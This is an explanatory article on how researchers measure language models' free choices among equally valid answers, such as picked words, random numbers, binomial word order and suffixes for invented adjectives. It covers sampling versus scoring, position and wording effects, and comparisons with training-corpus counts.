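# Free-Choice Tests of Language Models' Preferences and Their Relation to Training Data

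## What a free choice can show about a language model

A free-choice test gives a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) a request with several equally correct answers and records which one the model gives. Researchers repeat the request many times, or read the probabilities of the possible answers directly from the model, and then look for the cause of any pattern. The obvious hypothesis is that the model most often gives the answers that appeared most often in the text it learned from. Much of the work on free choices tests how much of the pattern this explains.

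Language models' free choices can be highly regular. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to "pick a word", and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The word is rare in ordinary English, where it ranks 113th by frequency among the 122 different words the models gave.

In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) make a similar request, for a number between 1 and 30. They define a preference as the way a model divides probability among equally valid answers in a given context. This definition does not imply that the model wants one answer more than another, or that an uneven division is a mistake, since all thirty numbers satisfy the request. Users also leave choices open in practical work, for instance when they ask for a program without naming a programming language, but those options usually differ in usefulness too, which makes the source of a preference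 harder to isolate.

### From training text to an answer

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "so long and thanks for" might assign 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". The program running the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An answer with more than one token therefore takes more than one choice. For example, the small open model Qwen3-4B writes 17 as a 1 followed by a 7, so the probability of 17 is the probability of 1 multiplied by the probability of 7 after that 1.

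Picking at random in proportion to the probabilities is called sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. A setting called temperature, written *T*, controls how even the probabilities are before sampling. The University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, gives the rule, in which *s*(*w*) is the network's raw score for token *w*:

*P*(*w*) = e^(*s*(*w*)/*T*) / Σ e^(*s*(*w′*)/*T*), summed over all tokens *w′*

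A sampling temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If two options have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 69% and 31%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 55% and 45%. At temperatures close to zero, the model picks the more likely option almost every time.

A count of a model's answers can mislead because it can hide a near tie. Huang and Liu found that Qwen3-8B, choosing among thirty allowed numbers, put 0.53 of the probability on 15 and 0.47 on 17. With greedy decoding, it would answer 15 every time.

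The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers have the network repeatedly predict the next token in a very large body of text, the training corpus, and adjust its internal numbers after each error. For open models, the corpus is mainly web pages. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has not been specially trained to follow requests. If asked to pick a word, it may well write another line of the exercise instead of choosing one.

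Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good answers to example requests.
- Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected by people or by another model, and raises the probability of the chosen one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form. The "preference" in the name belongs to the judges.
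- Reinforcement learning (RL), as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it, rewards a model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. Developers often use mathematics or programming tasks, where software can check the result.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, given some further base-model training, and then trained with SFT, DPO and RL. Ettinger and colleagues published the data for every stage, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at particular points in training. An outsider can therefore count how often a word occurs in the corpus and put the same question to the model before and after each stage. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately added instructions and worked reasoning to a late part of base training, so the base model was already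 trained on some assistant-style text, which makes the distinction between base model and assistant less clear.

### Four explanations of a regular choice

Two words joined by "and", which linguists call a binomial, make a convenient example because their order can change while the meaning stays the same. Morgan and Levy (2016), in *Abstract knowledge versus direct experience in processing of binomial expressions*, discuss binomials of very different frequency. "Bread and butter" is common and nearly fixed in order. "Sunglasses and sunscreen" is about a thousandth as frequent as the average familiar pair in their study. "Bishops and seamstresses" doesn't appear in either order in Google's phrase counts for nearly 500 billion words of books.

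A model that puts "bread" before "butter" may be repeating a pattern in its training data. Such a choice is a frequency echo if it matches how often the options themselves occur in that data. If the model's preferences are frequency echoes, its preference should be weaker or less steady for the sunscreen pair, which rarely occurs. The bishops may not occur at all, in which case the model should have no preference.

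"Serendipity" is rare in text overall, but it could still be common where people name a favourite word, and a general word count would miss that. Parikh's ranking therefore rules out the explanation that the model's choice reflects how often a word appears overall, but the choice could still reflect how often the word appears in some narrower context.

A model can instead generalise from related items. Across thousands of other pairs, the shorter word tends to come first, and so does the more powerful person. A model that has learned such patterns can apply them to a pair it has never seen, so it should have a preference about the bishops and seamstresses, and the direction should be predictable from other pairs. Word frequency can also matter here, because the more common of two words tends to come first in English. A model that follows this pattern is applying a general rule about single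 words, without any record of the pair.

Post-training can also give a model a fixed habit. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) had models produce random numbers after 100 different lead-in phrases. Asked for a digit from 0 to 9, a base model favoured 7 after one phrase and 1 after another. After SFT, the choice of phrase had almost no effect. Such a habit shows up as a difference between the base model and the assistant. But the distribution after SFT closely matched one that the base model already produced after some phrase, so in this case post-training selected a habit from those learned in pretraining.

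Finally, the choice may reflect how the question was asked rather than a preference. A model can favour the option listed first, or respond to a detail of wording that the researcher thought irrelevant. When Parikh asked for "a gemstone", 30% of the answers were "diamond". When he asked an earlier panel of 44 models for "a precious stone", 88% were. A researcher who used only one of these wordings would have reported either a weak preference for diamond or a very strong one.

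| Explanation | Frequent item | Rare item | Invented item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency echo | Clear preference for the option more common in the corpus | Same direction, but weaker or less steady | No preference |
| Generalisation from related items | Follows the general pattern, even against the item's own frequency | Follows the general pattern | Follows the general pattern |
| Habit fixed by post-training | Assistant differs from base model, or is much more consistent | The same gap, if post-training affected this kind of choice | The same gap, but only if the habit extends beyond particular words |
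| Artefact of the question | Changes with the wording or the order of the options | Changes likewise | Changes likewise |

Knowing how common an item is helps mainly with the explanations in the top two rows. A post-training habit or an artefact can look the same at any frequency, so detecting one requires comparing checkpoints or wordings. More than one explanation can also be true. A model might prefer "bread and butter" both because it saw that phrase in training and because the phrase fits a general pattern, and post-training might strengthen the preference.

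### "Not an echo" does not mean "independent of training"

A model's preference about an invented word cannot come from that word's frequency in the training data, but it can still come from other words in that data. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a test of this in which GPT-J, an older open model, had to turn invented adjectives into nouns, for example by adding "-ness". For the adjective classes where rule-based and similarity-based accounts make different predictions, the best match to GPT-J's choices was a simple model that compares the new word with stored examples and counts every occurrence of each example separately. The frequencies of similar words therefore shaped GPT-J's choices for the invented ones.

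Both echo and generalisation differ from a bias in the learner itself, meaning the network's architecture or the algorithm that trains it. If two orders are equally common in a corpus, for each pair and across all related pairs, nothing in the corpus favours either one. If several networks trained on that corpus from different random starting points all came to favour the same order, the preference would have to come from how they learn. A single network might have come to favour it by chance. Ordinary text is never balanced like this, so researchers who want to isolate the learner's bias have to build or edit the training data. Jurafsky and Martin mention one line of such work, in which linguists invent artificial languages to see which kinds are harder for a language model to learn.

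A prior is a learner's tendency to favour one option when evidence about the particular item is absent or balanced. It may have been learned from other items or may reflect the learner's bias, and a test on invented words alone cannot distinguish between these sources.

### The human experiments behind the method

Psychologists used invented words in tests long before language models existed. Berko's *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958) tested whether children learn rules of grammar or only store the forms they hear. A child who says "witches" may have memorised the word, so Berko used invented words such as "gutch", whose plurals the children could not have memorised. She showed children aged four to seven a picture of a bird-like animal, said "This is a wug", then showed them two and let them finish a sentence that needed the plural. 91% of the children said "wugs". Only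 36% could give "tasses" as the plural of "tass", although 91% could say "glasses", so knowing one word of a type did not guarantee that they could extend the pattern.

Most of Berko's items had a right answer. The twelve adults she tested for comparison came closest to making a free choice, on the few items where English has more than one pattern to follow. Half of them gave "bang" or "bung" as the past tense of the invented verb "bing", following "sang" and "clung", and the rest used the regular ending. Only one of 86 children said "bang". Most of the children had not yet learned "rang" (17% produced it), so they had little basis for forming an irregular past tense. People who knew different real verbs gave different answers for the same invented one, as one would expect if they were generalising from related words.

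Morgan and Levy tested 75 English speakers on 84 word pairs, half familiar and half new. They showed each pair in a sentence, in both orders, and asked which order sounded more natural. They varied which version came first on the screen so that a habit of picking the top one would not be mistaken for a preference about word order. They measured direct experience by each order's share of the pair's occurrences in a corpus. For general knowledge, they built a statistical model from seven tendencies, such as putting the shorter word first, and fitted it to several hundred other binomials.

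The two measures often agree on familiar pairs (the correlation was 0.59), which makes it hard to tell which one explains the model's choice. Pairs on which they disagree are more useful. For example, English tends to put men before women, yet "ladies and gentlemen" is far more common than the reverse. New pairs avoid the problem entirely because they have no frequency for the model to follow.

Both corpus frequency and the general tendencies influenced the choices. In the fitted results, when a familiar pair appeared in one order 90% of the time in the corpus, the odds of choosing that order were about 12 times those for a pair the corpus splits evenly. A 90% prediction from the general tendencies multiplied the odds by only about 2.5 for familiar pairs and about 1.8 for new ones. The effect for new pairs was still clearly above zero, whereas an account based on frequency alone had predicted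 no preference.

Morgan and Levy suggest treating general knowledge as a prior in the Bayesian sense, a starting expectation that gives way as evidence comes in. The simplest formula of that type puts the expected share of one order at

(*kπ* + *nf*) / (*k* + *n*)

where *π* is the share that general knowledge predicts, *k* is the weight of that prediction, *n* is the number of times the learner has met the pair and *f* is the share of those meetings in the order in question. Say *π* is 0.7, *k* is 10 and *f* is 0.2. With no meetings the expectation is 0.7. After five it is 0.53, and after a thousand it is 0.205, almost the observed frequency. Rare items fall in between, where neither source dominates. Morgan and Levy tested only the two ends of this range, so the gradual shift was a prediction. *Modeling idiosyncratic preferences*, a related corpus analysis, supports it: the more frequent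 a binomial is, the more nearly fixed its order tends to be.

They could not check what their participants had heard, so they estimated it. A phrase missing from Google's counts had appeared fewer than 40 times in 468 billion words, and a college-age speaker has encountered at most 350 million words, so the chance that a participant had come across any given new pair was at most about 3%. For a model such as Olmo 3, a researcher can search the training corpus instead.

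## How a choice is elicited, scored and compared with a corpus

Researchers can measure a model's choice by sampling, where they make the same request many times and count the answers, or by scoring, where they add each option after the request and read the probability that the model assigns to it. Sampling works with any chatbot, but scoring needs the model's token probabilities, which open models supply and commercial services often withhold. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) reports that OpenAI removed much of the access to these probabilities for one of its models.

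Asking a model which option is better or more likely cannot replace scoring the options. In one experiment, Hu and Levy measured how probable the last word of a sentence was as a plain continuation and how probable the same word was as the answer to a question about which word comes next. The two probabilities differed, generally by more when the question looked less like plain continuation. A model asked which word order it prefers may therefore name one order and write the other, which matters for whether its choice counts as a preference.

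### From token probabilities to a preference

Instead of multiplying the probabilities of an option's tokens, researchers usually add their natural logarithms:

log *P*(option) = Σ log *P*(token | request and earlier tokens)

Subtracting one option's total from the other's gives the log-odds, and zero means no preference. The log-odds *d* converts back to a probability of choosing the first option over the second:

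*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

Suppose a model gives "bishops and seamstresses" a log-probability of −14.2 at some point in a sentence, and the reverse order −16.5. The log-odds are 2.3, which means odds of about ten to one, or a 91% preference for putting the bishops first. (Some studies report surprisal, which is log-probability in base 2 with the sign reversed.) The 91% applies only when the model writes one of the two phrases. A log-probability of −14.2 is about one in 1.5 million, so a researcher would probably have to sample a very large number of sentences to see either phrase.

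*Black Big Boxes* (Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues, 2024) scores word order by subtracting log-probabilities, for example that of "wooden large box" from that of "large wooden box". Length hardly affects this comparison because both phrases contain the same words. When options differ in length, the difference greatly affects the score, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one.

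Dividing an answer's total log-probability by its number of tokens, to correct for length, can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose a model asked for a vegetable gives "kale", a single token, a probability of 0.04. It gives "Brussels" 0.01 and then "sprouts" 0.98, so "Brussels sprouts" has a probability of 0.0098. The model will answer "kale" about four times as often. But the average log-probability per token is −3.2 for "kale" and −2.3 for "Brussels sprouts", which ranks higher only because its second token is easy to predict. For a free choice, the plain sum is the better measure, provided it covers the whole answer.

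Covering the whole answer takes some care. When Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, scored models' "random" integers, he had to keep 1 apart from 17, which also begins with a 1 in many models. He therefore multiplied by the probability that the model stops after the number:

*P*(*n*) = Σ *P*(spelling) × *P*(stop | spelling), summed over two spellings of *n*

The two spellings are the number with and without a leading space, which most models treat as different tokens. In a check on the small model Qwen3-0.6B, the formula gave the most common answer a 57.9% share, compared with 58.7% in 5,000 sampled answers.

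A token's probability can be too high for the word it spells, because the token may also begin a longer word. In an example from *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024), "mat" may be the start of "matron". *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (Pimentel and Meister, 2024) showed that many linguistic studies had made errors of this type, and that correcting them changed some measured results.

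Several words can also express the same choice. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, point out that "computer" and "PC" split the probability of a single idea. They correct for this by reweighting each option according to its initial likelihood in that type of task. This suits questions with a right answer, but in a free choice the initial likelihood is the preference the researcher wants to measure, so the correction would remove it. Adding up the equivalent answers avoids this problem.

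Scoring can also describe answers the model would hardly ever give. In Ansari's check, only about 15% of Qwen3-0.6B's answers were just a valid number, and the 58% is a share of that 15%. With its default settings, the model almost always starts by writing out some reasoning, so a number has practically no chance of coming first. Ansari switched the reasoning off. Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that, in six chat models, the option letter with the highest first-token probability did not reliably match the answer the model went on to write.

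### Order and wording

If the request lists the options, their order can affect the choice. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of first names, numbers and fictional cities, in both orders and with 50 different wordings. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first-listed name 82% of the time. Order had almost no effect on GPT-5 Mini's choice of names, but it picked the first-listed city only 39% of the time. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that models choosing between two longer texts picked the first one between 11% and 92% of the time over 27 runs, so no standard correction could fit all of these cases.

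Researchers usually correct for position effects by asking the question in every order, or at least by rotating a longer list until each option has occupied each position. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) tested a heavily compressed version of Qwen3-0.6B on a question with a right answer: which items would be most useful in a power failure. The model chose position A in all four rotations, regardless of which option was there. But when its probabilities were averaged over the rotations, flashlights and batteries ranked first at 0.38, against 0.24 for the runner-up. Compression made this model worse, but even the uncompressed version changed its answer to 77% of questions under at least one of eight orders. For the larger Qwen3-1.7B, the figure was 55%. Both models are very small by current standards.

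However, balancing the order can hide a real preference. Suppose a model's preference for a word adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing it, and listing the word first adds 3 while listing it second subtracts 3. The model then picks the word 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, which looks close to indifference. Averaging the log-odds instead recovers the original 1, which corresponds to picking the word 73% of the time. A researcher who has only sampled answers should at least report the two orders separately.

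Open questions list no options, so they avoid order effects, but the answers can still depend on wording. For *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly" and put each one to four models 30 times. They then placed each request in 30 everyday scenarios, such as asking which well-known butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. The open model Olmo-3-7B-SFT answered "Monarch" every time to the plain request and in 93% of the scenarios. The share of its random-number answers that were 42 fell from 73% for the plain request to 13% in the scenarios.

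On average, 53% of the plain requests produced a concentrated answer, meaning that one answer made up more than 65% of the samples. Only about a quarter of those answers held across the scenarios. Some of this loss is reasonable, since a person might well pick a different number too when, as in one scenario, a teacher asks a student for one as a warm-up. The test therefore shows which choices hold across contexts, but it does not show that the others were measurement errors.

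Blumer and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only the wording of the question, and the preferences changed. The cause was obvious when Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked which of two names it "would put first" and overwhelmingly chose the one that comes first in the alphabet. Other wordings, such as "Please identify your preferred option among these two names", had unusual effects for no clear reason.

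### Sampling settings and sample size

Sampled answers also depend on sampling settings such as temperature, which divides the log-odds between two single-token options. Log-odds of 1 therefore give a 73% preference at temperature 1, which Blumer and colleagues used, and an 84% preference at temperature 0.6, which Vo and colleagues used.

When answers are longer than one token, a low temperature can create an apparent preference between equally likely answers. For example, if the names "Ivy", "Marian" and "Martin" are equally likely and the last two share the first token "Mar", that token has a probability of two thirds and "Ivy" has one third. At a temperature of 0.5 these become 80% and 20%, so "Marian" and "Martin" each get 40%, twice as much as "Ivy".

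Many programs also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, while top-p sampling adds tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a set total. Ansari found that a top-p cut at 0.95 usually changed little at temperature 1. But at temperature 0.7, it left Qwen3-0.6B with 5 of its 30 possible numbers on one computer and 11 on another, because tiny rounding differences changed which numbers were cut.

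Then there is chance. If a model truly picks an option with probability *p*, the usual 95% margin of error on a share from *n* independent answers is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points for 40 answers and 5 points for 400, so a 60% result from 40 answers is compatible with no preference between two options. Small samples can also miss rare answers. An option with a 1% chance will be absent from 40 answers about two thirds of the time. Scoring options by the probabilities the model assigns them has no sampling error, but neither scoring nor a larger sample makes up for using only one wording of the question.

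### A study of arbitrary word pairs

Crow Tech's *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, published in May 2026, deals with order, context and frequency together. Daniel Alonso ran the small company's in-house study with AI assistance for about $29. He asked 42 models to choose between the words in 30 ordinary pairs, such as "sweet" and "bitter". He gave each model each pair in both orders, with and without a preceding sentence of context, ten times per condition. The resulting 40 answers per model and pair are too few to conclude much from any single combination, but the study has 48,316 usable answers in total.

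Without context, the models picked the first word 75.8% of the time in the original order and 59.3% in the swapped order. These figures would be equal if only position mattered, and would add up to 100% if only the words mattered. Their average, 67.5%, measures the position bias. Half the gap between them, about 8 points, is the average advantage of the words that Alonso originally put first.

Alonso's longer article, also called *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random* (2026), reports this by model. LFM2-24B-A2B, from the company Liquid AI, took the first word 82% of the time and had almost no preference between words. GPT-5.4 took the second word 65% of the time. Some word preferences were strong even after balancing. "Sweet" was chosen 91% of the time, and "quiet" was chosen over "loud" 87% of the time. These preferences were also easy to reverse, as when a sentence about coffee served without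 milk raised the share of "bitter" from 10% to 99.8%.

Alonso then checked whether the models simply chose the more common word. The more common word won in 19 of the 30 pairs, and differences in general word frequency explained 5.5% of the variation between pairs (a correlation of 0.235). "Mellow" beat "sharp" with 70%, although "sharp" is about 14 times as common. With only 30 pairs, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.55, so a moderate link remains possible. The winners "sweet", "smooth" and "warm" are also the more pleasant words in their pairs, so meaning may have mattered more than frequency.

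### Counting the options in a corpus

For some open models, a researcher can count phrases in the training text itself instead of using a general frequency list. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that counts exact phrases of any length in corpora totalling 5 trillion tokens. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. All the occurrences of "bread and butter" are next to each other in this list, so the program only has to find the first and the last to calculate how many there are. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

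Older tables stored a separate count for each phrase. This took so much space that they usually included only phrases of up to five words and left out rare ones. Google's phrase counts, which Morgan and Levy used, have both limits.

Even an exact count of a word combines its different meanings. A count of "squash" includes the vegetable, the sport and the verb. Search tools also differ in what they treat as a match. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the guide to its public search service, the engine matches whole tokens, so a search for "a" counts the word and not the letter. A later version, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infini-gram mini*, searches 46 terabytes of text character by character. In that version, a search for "corn" also matches "acorn" and "corner" but misses "Corn", because searches are case-sensitive, according to infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*.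 Researchers have to search separately for spelling variants such as "yogurt" and "yoghurt", and group them the same way in the corpus counts and the model's answers.

Counts also depend on the corpus. "University of Washington" occurs about 2.3 million times in RedPajama, an open training corpus, and 3.2 million times in another, DCLM-baseline. Because corpora differ in size, the ratio between two options' counts is more informative than either count alone. Nobody outside the company can count phrases in a closed model's training data. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), an essay about building Infini-gram, suggests using open corpora as a rough substitute.

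A poor substitute for counts of training text can change the conclusion. Blumer and colleagues compared models' choices between first names with two such substitutes, both measures of popularity. The name that was more common in the 2020 US census won only 45–52% of the time, depending on the model. Alone, this result would suggest that popularity has no effect, but the name that was more common among babies born in 2020 won 65–75% of the time.

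Even with the right corpus, the researcher must decide what to count. Jumelet and colleagues took 9,396 phrases with two adjectives and compared the log-odds that Pythia-12b, an open model, gave to the two adjective orders with counts from its training corpus. The frequency of the single adjectives was almost unrelated to the model's choice of order (a rank correlation of 0.10). The correlation was 0.56 for the frequency of the adjective pair in each order, and fell to 0.49 when the noun was included. The longer phrase is closer to what the model has to write, but many of those phrases never occur in the corpus, so their counts can't predict which order the model will choose.

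### Frequency in context

Single-word counts do badly here for the same reason that they cannot settle the case of "serendipity": training teaches a model which tokens follow a given context. Take an invented corpus in which the words "Name a vegetable:" occur 200 times:

| Word | Occurrences in the whole corpus | Occurrences right after "Name a vegetable:" | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| corn | 1,200,000 | 10 | 5% |
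| potato | 900,000 | 30 | 15% |
| carrot | 300,000 | 120 | 60% |
| all others | – | 40 | 20% |

A model that answers "carrot" 60% of the time matches its training data exactly when the comparison uses conditional frequency, which is the number of times the word follows the context divided by the number of times the context appears. Raw frequency would wrongly suggest that the model is not repeating its training data, because "carrot" is the rarest of the three named words. "Corn" has a high total because it appears often in farming reports and recipes, which don't involve choosing a vegetable.

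Infini-gram can calculate conditional frequencies directly, but the exact context is often missing from the corpus. The engine can then use the longest ending of the request that does occur. If "Name a vegetable" never appeared, it might use "a vegetable", and the most common next words could be "garden" and "soup". A researcher could instead search for phrases with a similar purpose, such as "my favourite vegetable is". The researcher must then judge which phrases are similar enough, and a model that combines evidence from many of them is already generalising to some degree.

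Alonso's frequency check used only general word frequency. The explanations he lists as untested include how probable each word is given the request and how common it is as a one-word answer. For "sweet" and "bitter", the relevant count would be how often each word is the reply when someone has just offered both.

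## Forming new words from invented adjectives

Invented words, which linguists call nonce words, do not appear in the training corpus, so a model cannot copy their frequency. The same is true of a pair of familiar adjectives that never occur together. A consistent preference about a nonce word such as "cormasive" must come from what the model learned from other words, including real words that share some of its tokens.

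A test with a regular pattern can show that a model generalises, but not how. A model that had learned to add -s to nouns would turn "wug" into "wugs", but so would a model with no such rule that followed the pattern of similar stored words like "bug" and "rug". English turns adjectives into nouns less regularly. The suffixes -ity and -ness have nearly the same meaning, and adjectives ending in -ive can take either, as in "productivity" and "attractiveness". A rule and a comparison with similar words can then give different answers, so a language model's choices may indicate which method its behaviour is closer to.

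### The experiment on GPT-J

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues ran this test in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*. They used GPT-J, a 2021 model far weaker than current ones, because its training corpus, the Pile, is public. They chose four adjective endings. In the Pile, adjectives in -able mostly form nouns with -ity, and adjectives in -ish form them only with -ness. Adjectives in -ive and -ous use both, with -ive leaning towards -ity and -ous towards -ness.

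For each ending, they generated 50 nonce adjectives with a program that recombines letter sequences from real adjectives with that ending. They checked that the Pile contained neither the adjective nor either of its possible nouns. For each of 12 prompts, they took the noun with the higher total log-probability as GPT-J's choice. Some prompts were instructions, such as "Turn the given adjective into a noun". Others gave only the adjective and an arrow, or just the word "Noun" and a colon.

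### A rule learner and a similarity model

To interpret GPT-J's choices, Hofmann and colleagues fitted two much simpler models to the adjectives and nouns in the Pile and checked which made the same choices.

The Minimal Generalization Learner (MGL) extracts rules. Albright and Hayes (2003), in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, used it to model how people form past tenses, and verbs are the easiest way to see how it works:

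1. The MGL treats every pair of forms as a rule of its own, such as "ring" to "rang" and "stink" to "stank".
2. It compares the rules and keeps what they share, in this case a change of vowel before an "ng" sound. Adding "swim" and "swam" widens the rule to other nasal consonants.
3. It divides the number of words for which a rule gives the right form by the number of words that fit the rule's description. "Blink" fits this description, but its past tense is "blinked", so it lowers the score. The result is the rule's confidence, which the MGL reduces if the rule rests on few words.
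4. For a new word, the applicable rule with the highest confidence decides.

Rácz, Beckner and colleagues (2020) give the example of the verb "splive" in the *Supplementary Information* to their study of invented past tenses. The rule that produces "splived" is right for 698 of the 712 verbs it covers, which gives a confidence of 0.98 before the adjustment. The rule that produces "splove" is right for three verbs, including "drive", and wrong for five, such as "arrive", which gives 0.375. The MGL therefore scores "splived" higher.

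The Generalized Context Model (GCM) has no rules. It stores all the examples and compares the new word with each of them. The distance *d* between two words is the cost of turning one into the other, where adding or removing a sound costs 1 and replacing a sound with a similar one costs less. In the version that Rácz and colleagues describe, the similarity between a new word *i* and a stored word *j* is

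*η*(*i*, *j*) = e^(−*d*(*i*, *j*)/*s*)

The support for -ness is the share of the total similarity that comes from stored words with that suffix:

*S*(*i*, -ness) = Σ *n*(*j*) *η*(*i*, *j*) over the -ness examples / Σ *n*(*k*) *η*(*i*, *k*) over all examples

The setting *s* controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, and so how easily a few close neighbours can outweigh many distant ones. Rácz and colleagues used 0.9, which makes one word at a distance of 1 count as much as nine words at a distance of 3. Albright and Hayes chose 0.4, which makes it count as much as 148 of them.

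The model has two versions, which differ in the count *n*, added here to the formula. In the type version, *n* is always 1, so each noun counts once however common it is. In the token version, *n* is the number of times the noun occurs in the corpus. ("Token" here means one occurrence of a word, not a piece of a word.) The MGL also has a type and a token version, making four models in all.

The models predict different nouns for the nonce adjective "pepulative". Both versions of the MGL apply a rule that adds -ity after -tive, the rule with the highest confidence for this word. The type-based GCM also predicts -ity, because adjectives in -lative form 88 nouns with -ity and only 27 with -ness. But one of the closest neighbours is "manipulative", and the Pile contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" 26 times. The type-based GCM counts these two nouns equally, so they cancel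 out, while in the token-based GCM "manipulative" supports -ness by 59 to 1. Together with other close neighbours whose -ness nouns are common, this leads the token-based GCM to predict "pepulativeness", which GPT-J also prefers.

### How well the models match GPT-J

The table gives the number of different nouns in the Pile and the share of GPT-J's choices that each simple model matched, averaged over the 12 prompts.

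| Ending | Nonce example | Nouns with -ity / -ness | MGL, types | MGL, tokens | GCM, types | GCM, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | tegornable | 11,081 / 1,034 | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | friquish | 0 / 1,502 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | cormasive | 4,508 / 2,438 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | momogorous | 1,372 / 2,450 | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

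As expected, the regular endings do not distinguish the four models, because all of them always give -ity after -able and -ness after -ish. GPT-J was slightly less regular. Its match for -able was 89.3%, so it chose -ness about 11% of the time. With one prompt, it also preferred "turgeishity" and "prienishity", although the Pile has no nouns in -ishity.

For -ive and -ous, the token-based GCM matched GPT-J best. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J generalises by analogy with stored examples, and that rules cannot account for all of its choices. But for -ive, the token-based MGL was not significantly worse than the token-based GCM (66.2% against 68.8%), a difference of little more than one adjective in 50. For -ous, the token-based GCM was significantly better than all three alternatives, but its lead over the best rule model was only about two adjectives in 50.

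The results also do not favour analogy in general, since the type-based GCM, which is also analogical, had the lowest match of the four for both endings. Similarity combined with token counts fits GPT-J's choices, but it still misses about 30% of them, while guessing would miss half. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because a simple model gives one answer per adjective while GPT-J's answer can change with the prompt. The MGL is also only one kind of rule learner. It uses a single rule for each choice, and a learner that combined several rules might match GPT-J more closely.

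### Frequency effects on known words

The stronger evidence that GPT-J relies on stored examples comes from real words, where it could have remembered the noun itself. Hofmann and colleagues gave GPT-J the same prompts for 48,995 adjectives, each with one of ten endings. For each adjective, the -ity noun, the -ness noun or both appear in the Pile. For 89.5% of these adjectives, GPT-J preferred the noun that was more common in the Pile.

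A simple rule would do almost as well as GPT-J. According to the counts by ending that Hofmann and colleagues published, always choosing the usual suffix for each ending would be right for at least 86% of these adjectives. For -able, it would be right at least 90% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-J. The agreement of 84.2% for -ive and 78.8% for -ous is better evidence of memory for individual words, because these endings don't predict the suffix well.

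Hofmann and colleagues then took adjectives for which the Pile contains only one of the two nouns. They measured GPT-J's confidence as the difference in log-probability between the noun that occurs and the one that does not, and compared nouns that occur at most 10 times with nouns that occur more than 100 times. GPT-J was more confident about the frequent nouns for all ten endings and with every prompt, even for -less, which almost always takes -ness. The relative increase was larger for endings where the two suffixes compete more, and the amount of competition explained 75% of the variation. These results conflict with one theory of human language, which holds that people store irregular forms but produce regular ones by rule each time. If GPT-J worked like this, frequency would not affect its confidence about regular nouns.

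These results count against the idea that GPT-J stores no regular nouns. It may still have general knowledge about endings, because a learner that combines such knowledge with memory would behave similarly. Morgan and Levy's account suggests a formula in which a general expectation *π*, with weight *k*, has less influence relative to experience as the number of occurrences *n* grows. Suppose that *k* is 10, that *π* is 0.99 for a regular ending and 0.65 for a mixed one, and that the corpus always uses the expected suffix for the noun. Going from 5 occurrences to 500 then raises the log-odds from 5.0 to 8.5 for the regular ending (about 70%) and from 1.2 to 5.0 for the mixed one (about 320%). Frequency helps in both cases but matters more where the suffixes compete, which is the pattern GPT-J showed.

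There is some direct evidence that language models learn this way. Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, trained GPT-2, an even older model than GPT-J, on an artificial language of three-word strings. Each first word appeared with only one of two middle words, X or Y, so the first words formed two groups. The last word was A or B, with probabilities that depended on both earlier words. After one pass through the data, GPT-2 had learned how the groups differed but treated all the members of a group alike. With more training it distinguished the members, and it relied on the group mainly for the rare ones. Hierarchical regression, a standard statistical method that estimates groups and their members together, gave similar results. GPT-2 therefore showed frequency effects while also having learned about the groups.

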